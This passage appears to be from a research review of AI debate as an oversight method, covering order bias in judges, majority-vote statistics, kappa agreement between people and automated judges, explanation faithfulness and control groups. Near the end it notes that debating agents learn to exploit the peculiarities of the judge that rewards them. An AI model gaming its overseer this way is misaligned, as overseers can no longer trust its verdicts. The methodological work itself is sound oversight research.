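The AI judges, which date from 2023, needed the correction. GPT-3.5-Turbo had the largest positional bias, and GPT-4-Turbo was sometimes more than 98% confident in a verdict that it reversed after the swap. Khan and colleagues call the human bias, measured on 47 questions, minimal in contrast to that of the models, but also similar to GPT-4-Turbo's. Position mattered more to people when they saw only the question and two possible answers, since someone who is guessing has little else to go on. A no-argument control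 therefore needs its answers counterbalanced too. If the correct answer is listed first too often, the baseline will be wrong.

### When the second speaker has seen the first

In a sequential debate, like the one in the 2018 proposal, the second speaker reads the first speaker's turn before writing. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, compared this format with simultaneous debate on 145 questions without a correct answer, most of them moral dilemmas. Four AI models debated each other in pairs, and another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

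The second speaker won significantly more than half of the sequential debates in every pairing except that of the strongest debater, o3, with the weakest, Gemini 2.0 Flash. Carro and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the judge, but the second speaker also had a real advantage because it could answer the newest argument in every round and nobody could answer its last turn. Its arguments may have been better, and the experiment cannot separate that from a tendency to favour whatever comes last. The experiment also involved no human judges, and because the questions had no correct answers, it cannot show how much the format changes accuracy.

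The result still matters for a survey of people, because if the honest side always spoke second, high accuracy could come from the speaking order. Swapping the existing speeches would not fix this, because the side moved to first would be answering arguments the reader hadn't seen yet. The researcher has to generate a second debate in which the honest side speaks first. The two debates will contain different arguments, so the researcher can measure the effect of speaking order only by averaging over many questions.

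In their 2026 study of little-known technologies, Carro and colleagues avoided the problem by using simultaneous turns, citing the earlier result. They put the debate on each of 100 subtopics in both orders, making 200 debates. Each person read only one of these, so the orders are balanced only across people. This keeps position from favouring the correct side overall, as long as about equal numbers of people read each version.

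In the same study, Carro and colleagues used a different technique to control for order in panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before their final verdict. Each judge read the others' comments as a transcript, and the order of those comments might sway the judge. Carro and colleagues cite Hogarth and Einhorn for this concern, although that work is about people. They listed the judges' comments in one order in the first round and reversed it in the second, so every judge had the same average position. For a panel of three, the order was 1, 2, 3 and then 3, 2, 1.

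Judges with equal averages can still have unequal influence. Judge 1 speaks both first and last in that sequence, so if primacy and recency both occur, both effects favor judge 1. The researchers reduced this risk by randomly assigning which judges started with correct beliefs and which with false ones. When they compared panels with different majorities, they kept the assignment the same except for one judge. They used this procedure only for the AI panels, so it provides no evidence about order effects in groups of people.

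### What readers lose without side labels

The quiz also lacked side labels, which would have shown which agent picked each fact. Leaving them out has a separate effect that counterbalancing can't remove. A fact is weaker evidence when someone went looking for it, and readers can allow for this only if they know who did.

Suppose a database holds 20 facts about a person. If a statement about that person is true, each fact has a 30% chance of seeming to support it; if it is false, each has a 10% chance. An undecided reader who sees one fact picked at random, and finds that it seems to support the statement, should now be 75% confident that the statement is true. But an agent that searches all 20 facts for support will find at least one such fact 99.9% of the time if the statement is true and 88% of the time if it is false. Seeing that the agent found one should raise the reader's confidence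 only from 50% to 53%. Without labels, a reader may treat an advocate's best find as a random fact and give it far too much weight.

Labels also let respondents see when an agent has failed to find evidence for its side. In the example, an agent that finds none has almost certainly been given a false statement to defend. A respondent who knew that the hairdresser's profession was one agent's best evidence for the Austrian Empire could have rejected the statement with more confidence.

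This inference fails when the agent could not have found the evidence. Hildebrandt and colleagues took the quiz statements from their test set, whose links they had removed from the graph that the agents learned to search, so the direct link between Margaret Thatcher and Methodism was missing. Labels might have made respondents even more certain of the wrong answer, because the agent arguing for "true" would have seemed to have no case.

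The labels are hard to hide in a debate with rebuttals, because a reply reveals which side its author is on. Khan and colleagues told their AI judges which debater defended which answer. They also marked the quotations that really came from the story, and 81% of the 16 human judges who answered a questionnaire said that they relied mostly on quotes. These judges had something to check even if they distrusted both debaters. People who read unlabelled facts may judge more or less accurately than they did, and the quiz cannot show which.

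A survey could measure the difference by giving everyone the same facts in the same balanced set of orders and adding labels for half the respondents. Grouping the facts by agent as well can strengthen order effects. In the simplified belief-adjustment model, a reader who starts at 0.5 and reads six facts of strength 0.2, alternating between the sides, ends at 0.46 or 0.54, depending on which side comes last. If all three facts for one side come first, the reader ends at 0.38 or 0.62. A survey that groups its facts should therefore show each side first to half its respondents.

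## What a majority vote of human judges measures

Majority-vote accuracy is the share of statements on which most human judges gave the correct verdict. In the 2020 quiz by Hildebrandt and colleagues, 81.8% of individual verdicts were correct, and the majority was right on nine of the ten statements. The researchers based their claim that the arguments were informative on the majority's verdicts, but a majority can be much more accurate than its individual members, or less accurate.

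### Condorcet's theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, explained in 1785 why a majority can beat its members. Suppose that n people vote on a statement, where n is odd, and that each is right with probability p. The probability that most of them are right is:

P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over every k greater than n/2

Here k is the number of correct votes, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. If three people are each right 60% of the time, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time.

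The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* says that Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that everyone has the same probability of being right, above one half, and that their errors are independent. Independence means that learning one person is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong. Under these assumptions, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the group grows. If individual accuracy is below one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong in a larger group.

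The table applies the formula to 45 independent judges, the larger of the two participant counts reported for the quiz.

| Accuracy of each judge | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 40% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 75% |
| 60% | 91% |
| 65% | 98% |
| 81.8% | over 99.9999% |

### How a vote can hide weak arguments

If people can only guess without the arguments, and reading them raises accuracy from 50% to 60%, the arguments help ten people in every hundred, while forty still give the wrong verdict. But the accuracy of a majority vote of 45 judges rises from 50% to 91%. In a survey of ten statements, the majority would get nine or ten right almost four times out of five.

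A majority score of nine out of ten could therefore come from arguments that help each reader only modestly. The quiz's respondents did much better than 60% individually, but only the individual score shows this, because the majority score would probably have been the same if they had averaged 60%.

A majority vote can also hide large changes in individual accuracy. If the arguments raised that accuracy from 75% to 90%, or lowered it from 90% to 75%, a majority of 45 independent judges would be right almost every time both before and after.

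### One wrong majority is too many

The quiz's majority was wrong on one of the ten statements, which was about whether Person 6, Margaret Thatcher, was a Methodist. The theorem predicts far fewer mistakes. If 45 people each had an independent 81.8% chance of being right, the majority would be wrong on about six statements in ten million. The chance of at least one wrong majority in a ten-statement quiz would be about six in a million.

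Errors clustered by statement. An average of about eight of the 45 respondents were wrong on each statement, but at least 23 were wrong about Thatcher's religion. Average accuracy on the other nine statements must therefore have been higher than the overall figure, between 85% and 91%.

The respondents did not need to influence each other for this to happen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, votes cast in secret can still have common causes, such as shared evidence, that make people right or wrong together. Everyone in the quiz read the same six facts about Thatcher.

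In *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, Dietrich and List (2002) assume that each juror is more likely than not to reach the verdict that an ideal reader would draw from the evidence. As the jury grows, the majority becomes almost certain to match the ideal reader, who is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and every juror finds it convincing. Adding jurors cannot correct the mistake, because the new jurors see the same hair.

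If each juror matches the ideal reader with the same probability r, and the evidence is misleading with probability d, then:

majority accuracy = (1 − d) × M + d × (1 − M)

M is Condorcet's formula with r in place of p. For a large jury, M is close to 1, so majority accuracy is close to 1 − d.

This model can reproduce the quiz's results. If the facts are misleading for one statement in ten, and respondents match the ideal reader 90% of the time, then they are right 90% of the time on nine statements and 10% of the time on the other. Individual accuracy is then 82%, and majority accuracy is 90%. Other combinations of these two rates would also fit, and one misleading statement is too few to estimate how often R2D2 would mislead people. But the model explains how such accurate individuals could produce a wrong majority, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

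Correlated errors do not always limit a majority in this way. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that a very large group's error rate equals the probability that shared circumstances push individual accuracy below one half. If a confusing layout lowers everyone's accuracy from 80% to 65%, a large enough majority still finds the right answer, but adding judges makes the majority more likely to be wrong if a misleading fact lowers accuracy to 40%.

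### How much evidence 440 verdicts contain

Majority-vote accuracy in the quiz rests on ten observations, however many people took part. For nine correct out of ten, the usual 95% interval for the true accuracy runs from roughly 55% to nearly 100%. If the true accuracy were at the lower end, a majority would get nine or more statements right only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper end, a majority would get nine or fewer right only 2.5% of the time. The interval describes how the majority might do on other statements of the same kind, so it assumes that the ten were a fair sample of them.

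If the majority vote on each of the ten statements were a coin toss, the probability of getting nine or ten right would be (10 + 1)/1,024, or 0.011, so the respondents were very unlikely to have been guessing. But comparing their results with chance does not replace a control in which respondents judge the statements without seeing any arguments.

The individual score seems to rest on much more evidence, since 44 people judging ten statements give 440 verdicts. However, if many people are wrong about a statement for the same reason, each extra wrong verdict adds little information. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

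design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of verdicts per statement, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike verdicts on the same statement are than verdicts on different ones. ρ is 0 if errors do not cluster and 1 if the verdicts on each statement are either all right or all wrong. Dividing the number of verdicts by the design effect gives the number of independent verdicts that would contain as much information.

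With m = 44 and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 43 × 0.2 = 9.6, so the 440 verdicts give about as much information as 46 independent ones. This widens the 95% interval around 81.8% from 78–85% to about 71–93%. The interval should be somewhat wider still, because ten statements give only a rough idea of how much statements differ.

Hildebrandt and colleagues do not report ρ, so 0.2 is an assumption. It would be about right if 30% of respondents had been correct about Thatcher and 88% about each of the other nine statements. The lowest estimate of ρ compatible with most respondents being wrong about Thatcher is about 0.07, which would still make the 440 verdicts equivalent to only about 110 independent ones.

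Inviting more people would barely have increased the effective number of verdicts. At ρ = 0.2, a hundred times as many respondents would have raised it from 46 to 50, while twice as many statements would have raised it to 92. The design effect does not account for differences between people. Each respondent gave ten verdicts, and some people are better at such quizzes than others, so a full analysis has to allow for clustering by respondent as well as by statement.

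Researchers who use panels of AI models as judges have found the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models had an average correlation of 0.206, so a test that treated their votes as independent understated the variance by a factor of about 1 + 9 × 0.206 = 2.85. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine was equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. We cannot use these figures to estimate ρ for people because they come from AI models, but they show how much a simple count of votes can overstate the evidence.

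Such a panel may still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that a panel of 21 AI judges outperformed every individual judge, even though their votes were worth about 2.6 independent ones. But in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was correct on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was correct on 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong option, so the best model was often outvoted by others that shared a mistake.

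### When majorities amplify a shared error

A majority vote can be less accurate than the average voter, even when the average voter is right more than half the time. Suppose people answer "false" whenever they are unsure. They might be right about 95% of false statements and only 40% of true ones, an average of 67.5% in a balanced survey. The majority vote of a large panel would then be right about every false statement and wrong about every true one, for a score of 50%. *Quorums enable optimal pooling of independent judgements in biological systems* derives this result for groups in general and shows that a different voting threshold can avoid it. In this example, the panel could classify a statement as true whenever more than a quarter of its members vote "true".

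A survey can detect this pattern by reporting accuracy separately for true and false statements. The only wrong majority in the quiz rejected a true statement, which fits the pattern, but one case is not enough to establish it.

Confidence can make a shared error look more convincing. *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* reports experiments in which people chose between two answers and rated how sure they were, with many questions deliberately included because most people get them wrong. People were surer of popular answers, whether or not those answers were correct. Higher confidence therefore went with correct answers on questions that the majority got right, but with wrong ones on questions that the majority got wrong.

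The proposed explanation is that people sample clues about a question from a largely shared pool, choose the answer that most of their clues support, and feel confident if the clues agree. If the pool is misleading, people whose clues agree will be confident in the wrong answer. The six facts in each quiz round are an unusually explicit pool of this kind.

Koriat (2015), in *When Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tested what happens when the more confident member of a simulated pair decides. The pair did better than its better member on questions that the majority got right, but worse on those that the majority got wrong. This makes it less reassuring that confident verdicts in the quiz were correct more often than unconfident ones. Nine of the ten statements had correct majorities, so Koriat's account predicts that result even if the people who were wrong about Thatcher were surer than those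 who were right.

Discussion can also spread errors. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), which reviews research on crowd judgement, notes that social influence can amplify correlated errors. The quiz's ban on discussion was therefore sensible.

### Choosing a score

Each way of combining verdicts answers a different question.

| Score | Question it answers | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Individual average | How often is one reader right? | Whether errors cluster on a few statements |
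| Simple majority | On how many statements would a panel be right? | Changes that do not cross the halfway line |
| Confidence-weighted majority | How accurate is a panel that gives surer members more influence? | Errors that people share and feel sure about |

The average reader's accuracy and the majority's accuracy can give very different impressions of the same arguments. Suppose that arguments raise the share of correct verdicts from 45% to 55% on six statements and lower it from 95% to 80% on four others. The average reader is right 65% of the time both before and after, while the majority goes from judging four statements correctly to judging all ten correctly. A researcher who wants to know whether arguments help a person judge would report no average gain, while one who plans to let panels decide would report a large one. However, a lead of 55 to 45 might easily disappear with a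 different panel.

The average accuracy of individual judges is the right score if an informative argument is defined as one that raises verdict accuracy. Reporting this average for each statement as well would show where the arguments helped judges and where they misled them. Majority-vote accuracy is useful if a panel will make the real decisions and the survey uses a panel of the same size.

Confidence-weighted voting tries to use information that a simple majority discards. If a person has a probability c of being right, the vote gets the weight:

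weight = ln(c / (1 − c))

*Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* (Meyen, Sigg and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of three students judging a criminal case. One is 76% sure that the suspect is innocent, and the other two are each 51% sure that he is guilty. A simple majority vote finds him guilty. A confidence-weighted vote gives the first student's vote a weight of 1.15 and the other two votes 0.04 each, so it finds him innocent, with 75% confidence.

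Meyen and colleagues put 21 students into seven groups of three. Each student watched a different sequence of red and blue disks and judged whether a fair or a biased coin had produced it. Simple majorities were right 66.7% of the time and weighted majorities 76.2%, the same as groups that discussed the question. But the researchers had designed two of the four scenarios so that one confident member should overrule two unsure ones, which favours weighting. The students also had separate evidence, and Meyen and colleagues warn that the method assumes independent judgements, which radiologists looking at the same X-ray cannot provide. People reading the same debate cannot provide them either.

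In the quiz, accuracies of 89% for confident votes and 68.4% for unconfident ones would make one confident vote count as much as 2.7 unconfident ones. This weighting might have changed the verdict on Thatcher if the people who recognised her were the confident ones, but the arguments would not have caused the change. If people were instead more confident in the popular answer, weighting would have strengthened the wrong verdict. Weighting brings no benefit where confidence does not predict accuracy, as *Wisdom of crowds and collective decision-making in a survival situation* found in a ranking task.

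An even number of judges also makes ties possible. Forty-four people who are all guessing will split 22 to 22 on about 12% of statements. Leaving out tied statements would remove some of the hardest ones and make the majority look more accurate than it is. Breaking ties with a coin toss is fairer, but 44 independent judges of equal ability are then exactly as accurate as 43. For example, if two judges are each right 60% of the time, both are right 36% of the time and they disagree 48% of the time. The coin toss settles half of those ties correctly, so the pair is right 60% of the time, the same as one judge.

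Confidence can be a more useful tie-breaker when more confident judges are more often right. In *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface*, weighting votes by reported confidence beat a simple majority at every even group size from two to eight, and also for groups of five and seven. Researchers should choose their tie-breaking rule before seeing the votes. Hildebrandt and colleagues state no rule for ties and apparently did not need one, since they report a majority verdict on all ten statements.

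## What agreement with an automated judge shows

Hildebrandt and colleagues called their automated judge "aligned with human intuition" because it gave the same verdict as the human majority on all ten true-or-false quiz statements. But the judge and the majority each got only one statement wrong, so they were both right, and therefore agreed, on at least eight of the ten.

Given their accuracy, the two could differ only in which statement each got wrong. If each had made its mistake on a random statement, they would have made it on the same one a tenth of the time. The only evidence of alignment beyond accuracy is therefore that both misjudged the statement about Margaret Thatcher's religion.

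That coincidence is easy to explain, because the only religious fact on Thatcher's list pointed to a different church. Answering "true" whenever a listed fact supports the statement also gives these ten verdicts, if the award for *The Pianist* counts as support. So perfect agreement in this quiz is no better evidence that the neural network reasons like a person than that this simple rule does.

Pooling the votes also hid some disagreement. Between 82% and 92% of individual verdicts matched the judge's, depending on how many respondents were wrong about Thatcher.

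### Correcting agreement for accuracy

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency to test whether people and image-recognition networks make mistakes on the same pictures. It starts from how often two judges would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

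Two judges who are each right 90% of the time should agree on 82% of statements. Cohen's kappa, written κ, measures how far they exceed this, as a share of the most they could exceed it by:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the judges' mistakes coincide only as often as they would by chance, and a κ of 1 means that they make exactly the same mistakes. The quiz's majority and automated judge have a κ of 1. If one of them had been wrong about a different statement, they would have agreed on eight out of ten, and κ would have fallen to −0.11, slightly below chance.

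The result for individual respondents is less striking. A person who is right 81.8% of the time should agree with a judge who is right 90% of the time on about 75% of statements. The observed agreement of 82% to 92% gives a κ of roughly 0.3 to 0.7. This result also depends entirely on the Thatcher statement, the only one the judge got wrong.

Researchers more often calculate κ from the verdicts, "true" or "false", than from whether each verdict was right. Accuracy still affects this version. Suppose the judge's only mistake was to reject a true statement and the majority's only mistake was to accept a false one. They would share no mistakes, but κ calculated from their verdicts would be about 0.6, because both were mostly right.

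An automated judge's agreement with people should also be compared with people's agreement with each other, since people do not all make the same mistakes. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of how people and models group visual elements, κ between pairs of people averaged 0.489 and ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. An automated judge with a κ of 0.5 might therefore resemble a typical person as closely as another person does. The study also found that greater accuracy did not guarantee greater similarity. The image model SigLIP was more accurate than people, but its successes had a correlation of 0.53 with theirs, compared with 0.81 for Claude Opus 4.6.

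### Why the judge has to make mistakes

Geirhos and colleagues advise against tests on which either side is perfect or merely guessing. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) show in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is 0 if only one judge makes mistakes, however many, and undefined if neither does. They recommend an accuracy of around 75%, and no more than 90%, with at least 1,000 trials for each judge. In their simulations, 95% intervals for κ were still about 0.2 wide with 400 trials.

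Klein and colleagues normally estimate such intervals by resampling the trials many times and recalculating κ. This wouldn't work for the quiz, because about 35% of resamples would leave out the Thatcher statement, making κ undefined, and nearly all the others would give a κ of exactly 1. The interval would show no uncertainty, even though the result depends on that one statement.

Using more statements would have helped, but recruiting more respondents would not, because the automated judge gives only one verdict per statement. The same 44 respondents could have covered 440 statements if each had received ten that nobody else received. At its accuracy of 75.1% on the full test set, the judge would have been wrong on about 110 of these. With only one person's answer per statement, the researchers could not have taken a majority vote, but they could have measured whether people tended to be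 wrong where the judge was.

A researcher who knows the automated judge's verdicts in advance can also choose statements so that it is wrong on exactly half. Expected agreement is then 50% whatever the accuracy of the human judges, and the formula reduces to:

κ = 2 × observed agreement − 1

Such a survey no longer shows how accurate anyone would be on an ordinary mix of statements, so the researcher needs a separate random sample to measure that. The researcher also needs to check the true/false labels by hand, because if a statement labelled false is actually true, a person and the judge who both accept it will seem to share a mistake.

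People and an automated judge could have a high κ on many statements and still reason differently. Geirhos and colleagues describe similar mistakes as necessary but not sufficient evidence of a similar strategy, because two methods can produce the same output. To find out whether people and the judge rely on the same arguments, a researcher needs evidence other than their verdicts.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

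An explanation of a model's output is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached that output. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that researchers often confuse the two. They give the example of a court that uses a program to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. A convincing explanation that misrepresents the program's reasoning may be the worst kind in this case, because the judge will rely on it.

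Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but they learn nothing about how the program works. Arguments can likewise be informative, meaning they raise verdict accuracy, without showing why the automated judge decided as it did.

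Someone who only wants to know whether debates help people can accept that. Hildebrandt and colleagues wanted users to correct the program, so they also needed to know what the judge's verdict depended on. Replacing the false record of Barack Obama's birthplace changes the verdict only if the verdict depended on that record.

Their program can reasonably be called faithful, since its judge receives nothing about the person in question except the arguments. But readers see each argument as a printed sentence, while the judge receives it as 384 numbers, 64 for each relation and thing in the path and in the statement. These learned numbers, called embeddings, can carry information that the sentence lacks, as in the Mandela debate. Readers who see that Person 4 was born in Vienna think of Austria, but the judge may have drawn as much from its numbers for *From Here to Eternity* as from its numbers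 for Vienna.

Jacovi and Goldberg advise researchers to test any claim that a model is interpretable by design, but not by asking people what they think of its explanations. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness, because any explanation simpler than the model will sometimes depart from it.

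Later researchers have not settled on a measure. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares two automated classifiers that labelled the written reasoning of language models as faithful or not. The classifiers gave the same label in 73.1% of 10,276 cases, but κ was only 0.28. In the cases that tested for sycophancy, κ was 0.06.

### Which argument decided the verdict

A survey could ask each respondent which of the six facts mattered most, then check whether the automated judge gave that fact the most weight. A respondent guessing at random would match the judge one time in six. No study of a debate system appears to have made this comparison for individual verdicts. Khan and colleagues asked their human judges only what they generally relied on.

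The argument scores that R2D2 uses to reward its agents don't reliably show what decided a verdict. R2D2 scores each argument separately, but the judge adds the arguments together before it replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose two arguments contribute 3 and −2 to one part of the network. Scored separately, they give 3 and 0, so the second seems to have no effect. Together they give 1, so the second has removed two-thirds of the first one's effect.

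Researchers can also compare people's choices with those of simple rules. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) does this for a task about what activates parts of an image-recognition network. Participants' choices matched a rule based on the most eye-catching part of the image better than one based on its centre. But agreement (κ) never rose above about 0.40, either among participants or between participants and rules, so no single rule accounted for people's choices. In the quiz, a similar comparison could have shown whether the automated judge predicted people's mistakes better than the rule of looking for one supporting fact.

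Removing an argument tests its influence more directly. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such measures. Comprehensiveness is how much a model's output changes when the supposedly important parts of the input are removed. Sufficiency is how closely the output stays the same when only those parts remain. In a debate, one group of people would read all the arguments and another would read all but one, while the automated judge would score both versions. If removing the argument changes people's verdicts but not the judge's, the people and the judge were relying on different evidence.

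Two of the six facts in Person 4's list mention Vienna, so a reader who sees only one of them will probably still answer "true". Removing the facts one at a time would wrongly suggest that neither matters. Their effects are not independent, so the researcher has to remove both together.

The test also needs many people, because someone who has read a fact in one version of a list will still know it when reading a version that omits it. Each version needs about 80 readers to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct verdicts from 80% to 60%. The full list and the six versions with one fact missing would therefore need about 560 readers for a single statement, although the same people could judge several statements if they read only one version of the list for each.

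Hildebrandt and colleagues ran their removal test only on the automated judge, so it doesn't show whether people would respond to the shortened lists in the same way.

### Predicting the model's output

If people understand what determines a model's output, they should be able to predict it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see the original input, output and explanation, then predict the model's output for a changed input.

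In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) used the second version. They took 50 yes-or-no questions with GPT-4's answers and paired each with seven altered questions. "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" might become "Could a cheetah outrun a sports car?" Participants saw only the original question and answer in one phase, and also saw GPT-4's explanation in the other. They were instructed to predict what "the robot" would answer, not to give their own opinion, and they rated their confidence and explained each guess.

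Hong and Roth report that the explanations improved people's predictions. They also had two language models make predictions. Explanations improved the weaker model's accuracy by 30 to 32 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by 15 to 16, partly because the stronger model already predicted well without them. Because the gain differs so much between models, a model's gain is a poor estimate of the gain for people.

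A prediction test, like an agreement test, needs cases where the model is wrong. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants first classified 20 texts from each of two collections, then used explanations to predict a model's classifications. The researchers chose texts on which each method was 80% to 90% accurate. A participant who ignored the explanations and always gave the correct classification would have predicted 16 to 18 of the 20 outputs. Only the other two to four texts could show whether a participant understood the model or just knew the correct classification.

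For a debate, the survey would ask "What will the program decide?" as well as "Is the statement true?" If people can use the arguments to predict the automated judge's mistakes without making the same mistakes themselves, the arguments have taught them something about the judge. Measuring only agreement would miss this, because every such case would count as a failure of alignment.

Some researchers now use a model in place of the person who makes the predictions. *ConSim* (2025) gives a language model examples of another model's output, with or without explanations, and has it predict that model's output on new examples. This makes large tests affordable. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that the predicting model can bypass the explanations. If it can infer the likely output from the input alone, it may predict well even when the explanation would be useless to a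 person.

### Debates evaluated without people

Several later debate systems have had no human judges. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (Kori, Rago and Toni, 2025) uses a debate to explain why a classifier assigned an image to one class rather than the next most likely one. Two agents each argue for one of the classes, using visual features the system has learned as their arguments. Each agent has its own classifier, trained before the debate, which it applies to its own arguments and the other agent's.

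Kori and colleagues measure consensus, the share of images on which the two agents end up choosing the same class. They also measure persuasion rate, the share on which the second agent ends up choosing the first agent's initial class. The table gives their results on photographs of animal faces for two kinds of network.

| Classifier | Consensus | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, correct training labels | 24% | 27% |
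| DenseNet-121, 10% of labels switched | 44% | 41% |
| DenseNet-121, untrained | 26% | 77% |
| ResNet-18, correct training labels | 57% | 48% |
| ResNet-18, 10% of labels switched | 89% | 56% |
| ResNet-18, untrained | 13% | 16% |

These figures are weak evidence of an argument's quality. The highest persuasion rate comes from a network with random weights, which has learned nothing about animals. In that network's debates, the second agent adopted the first agent's original class 77% of the time, but the two agreed only 26% of the time. The first agent must therefore have abandoned its original class in at least 51% of the debates.

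It is also unclear whether a high score is good. Because Kori and colleagues train the agents to disagree, they treat high values as a sign that features meant for one class have leaked information about the other. But they also interpret low values in the untrained networks as a sign of the classifier's uncertainty. In both cases, the features are tested only on the agents' classifiers. A feature that changes a classifier's output may mean nothing to a person, and Kori and colleagues leave interpreting the features to future work with experts.

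Their other measures are better suited to the purpose. One is how often the arguments in a debate are enough to reproduce the original classifier's output. For correctly trained DenseNet-121 networks, the arguments were enough on 96% of human faces and 99% of animal faces, compared with 74% and 70% for Grad-CAM, a common method that highlights regions of an image. This tests faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers should measure without human opinions.

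Sukovic and Radanovic (2024), in *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, trained an automated judge on assumed rather than actual human preferences. Their agents debate treatments for patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, using the records of 18,585 patients. The agents reveal six of the 44 features in a patient's record, such as measurements of the patient's condition, and a neural network judges which of two treatments those six features better justify. To train the network, Sukovic and Radanovic assumed that a human judge would always choose the treatment the clinician had given over a randomly chosen alternative.

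The judge picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time when given six random features, and about 70% when given the top six from SHAP, a standard method for ranking what influenced a model. When agents chose all six features to support that treatment, the judge picked it nearly 90% of the time.

Sukovic and Radanovic got their most useful result by training "confuser" agents to argue for the other treatment, with each side choosing three features. The judge's agreement stayed at about 85% with agents that had learned by debating. It fell to 38% with an agent that had learned to argue without an opponent, so the confuser usually won. Nearly 90% agreement without opposition therefore did not guarantee that an argument could survive a reply, and a survey that shows people only one side could be misleading in the same way.

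But "correct" in this experiment means only that the judge chose the same treatment as the clinician. The clinician's choice counts as the preferred one even for patients who died. No doctor read the six features, so the results can't show that such evidence would help a doctor choose well. Sukovic and Radanovic acknowledge that real people would disagree with each other and bring beliefs and biases that agents might learn to exploit.

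There are still good reasons to use automated judges in place of people. Sukovic and Radanovic trained their debating agents for about 50 million steps, far more than people could supervise. An automated judge can also assess a debate with one argument removed, then assess the full debate with no memory of the first version. This makes it practical to run thousands of removal tests, or to train an opponent that searches for weaknesses.

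The main objection is that the agents learn to influence the judge that rewards them. The more they adapt to its peculiarities, the less its verdicts show how people would judge, even if the two agreed at the start. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) defends an automated prediction test by citing earlier evidence that its scores correlate with people's ratings of how useful explanations are. That evidence supports using the test for a first selection of explanations, but it does not establish that the explanations lead people to correct verdicts. A correlation found with one set of explanations also may not hold after agents have trained against the test. Researchers who rely on such a judge would have to compare it with people again after training, using new debates that include some the judge gets wrong.

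## 2022 to 2024: adding comparison groups

People who took the 2020 quiz judged correctly 81.8% of the time, but nobody measured how often they would have been right without the six facts. That rate could have been far above the 50% one might assume because half of the ten statements were true.

Suppose a survey asks whether an unnamed celebrity is a Calvinist. Few celebrities are, so a sensible person who has read nothing will answer "false". If people answer "false" to such statements 80% of the time, whether or not they are true, and only 30% of the statements are true, then:

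accuracy without arguments = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62

With equal numbers of true and false statements, the same habit gives exactly 50%. But people can also judge statements by how common the attribute is. In each of the quiz's four categories other than gender, the true attribute (such as being an author) is probably more common among celebrities than the false one (such as being an engineer). Without reading any of the facts, a person who accepted the common attributes, rejected the rarer ones and guessed on the two statements about gender would average nine out of ten.

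Hildebrandt and colleagues may have accidentally caused this pattern when they substituted other values to make the false statements, since most religions and nationalities are rare among celebrities. Few people would guess nine out of ten correctly, but scores without the facts could still vary widely. The facts helped a great deal if respondents would have scored 50% without them, but misled respondents if they would have scored 85%.

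A control group that reads no arguments lets researchers measure the effect of the arguments instead of guessing it. Two 2022 studies of debate compared judges who read arguments with judges who did not, and neither found that the arguments helped.

### One argument for each answer

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. For each question, the researchers kept the correct answer and one wrong answer that had tempted earlier readers.

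The researchers hired 14 freelance writers, who read each story in full. A writer argued for one of the two answers in up to 500 characters and added one to three quotations from the story. The researchers did not tell the writers which answer was correct. Each time a judge chose a writer's answer, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. The published collection contains 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

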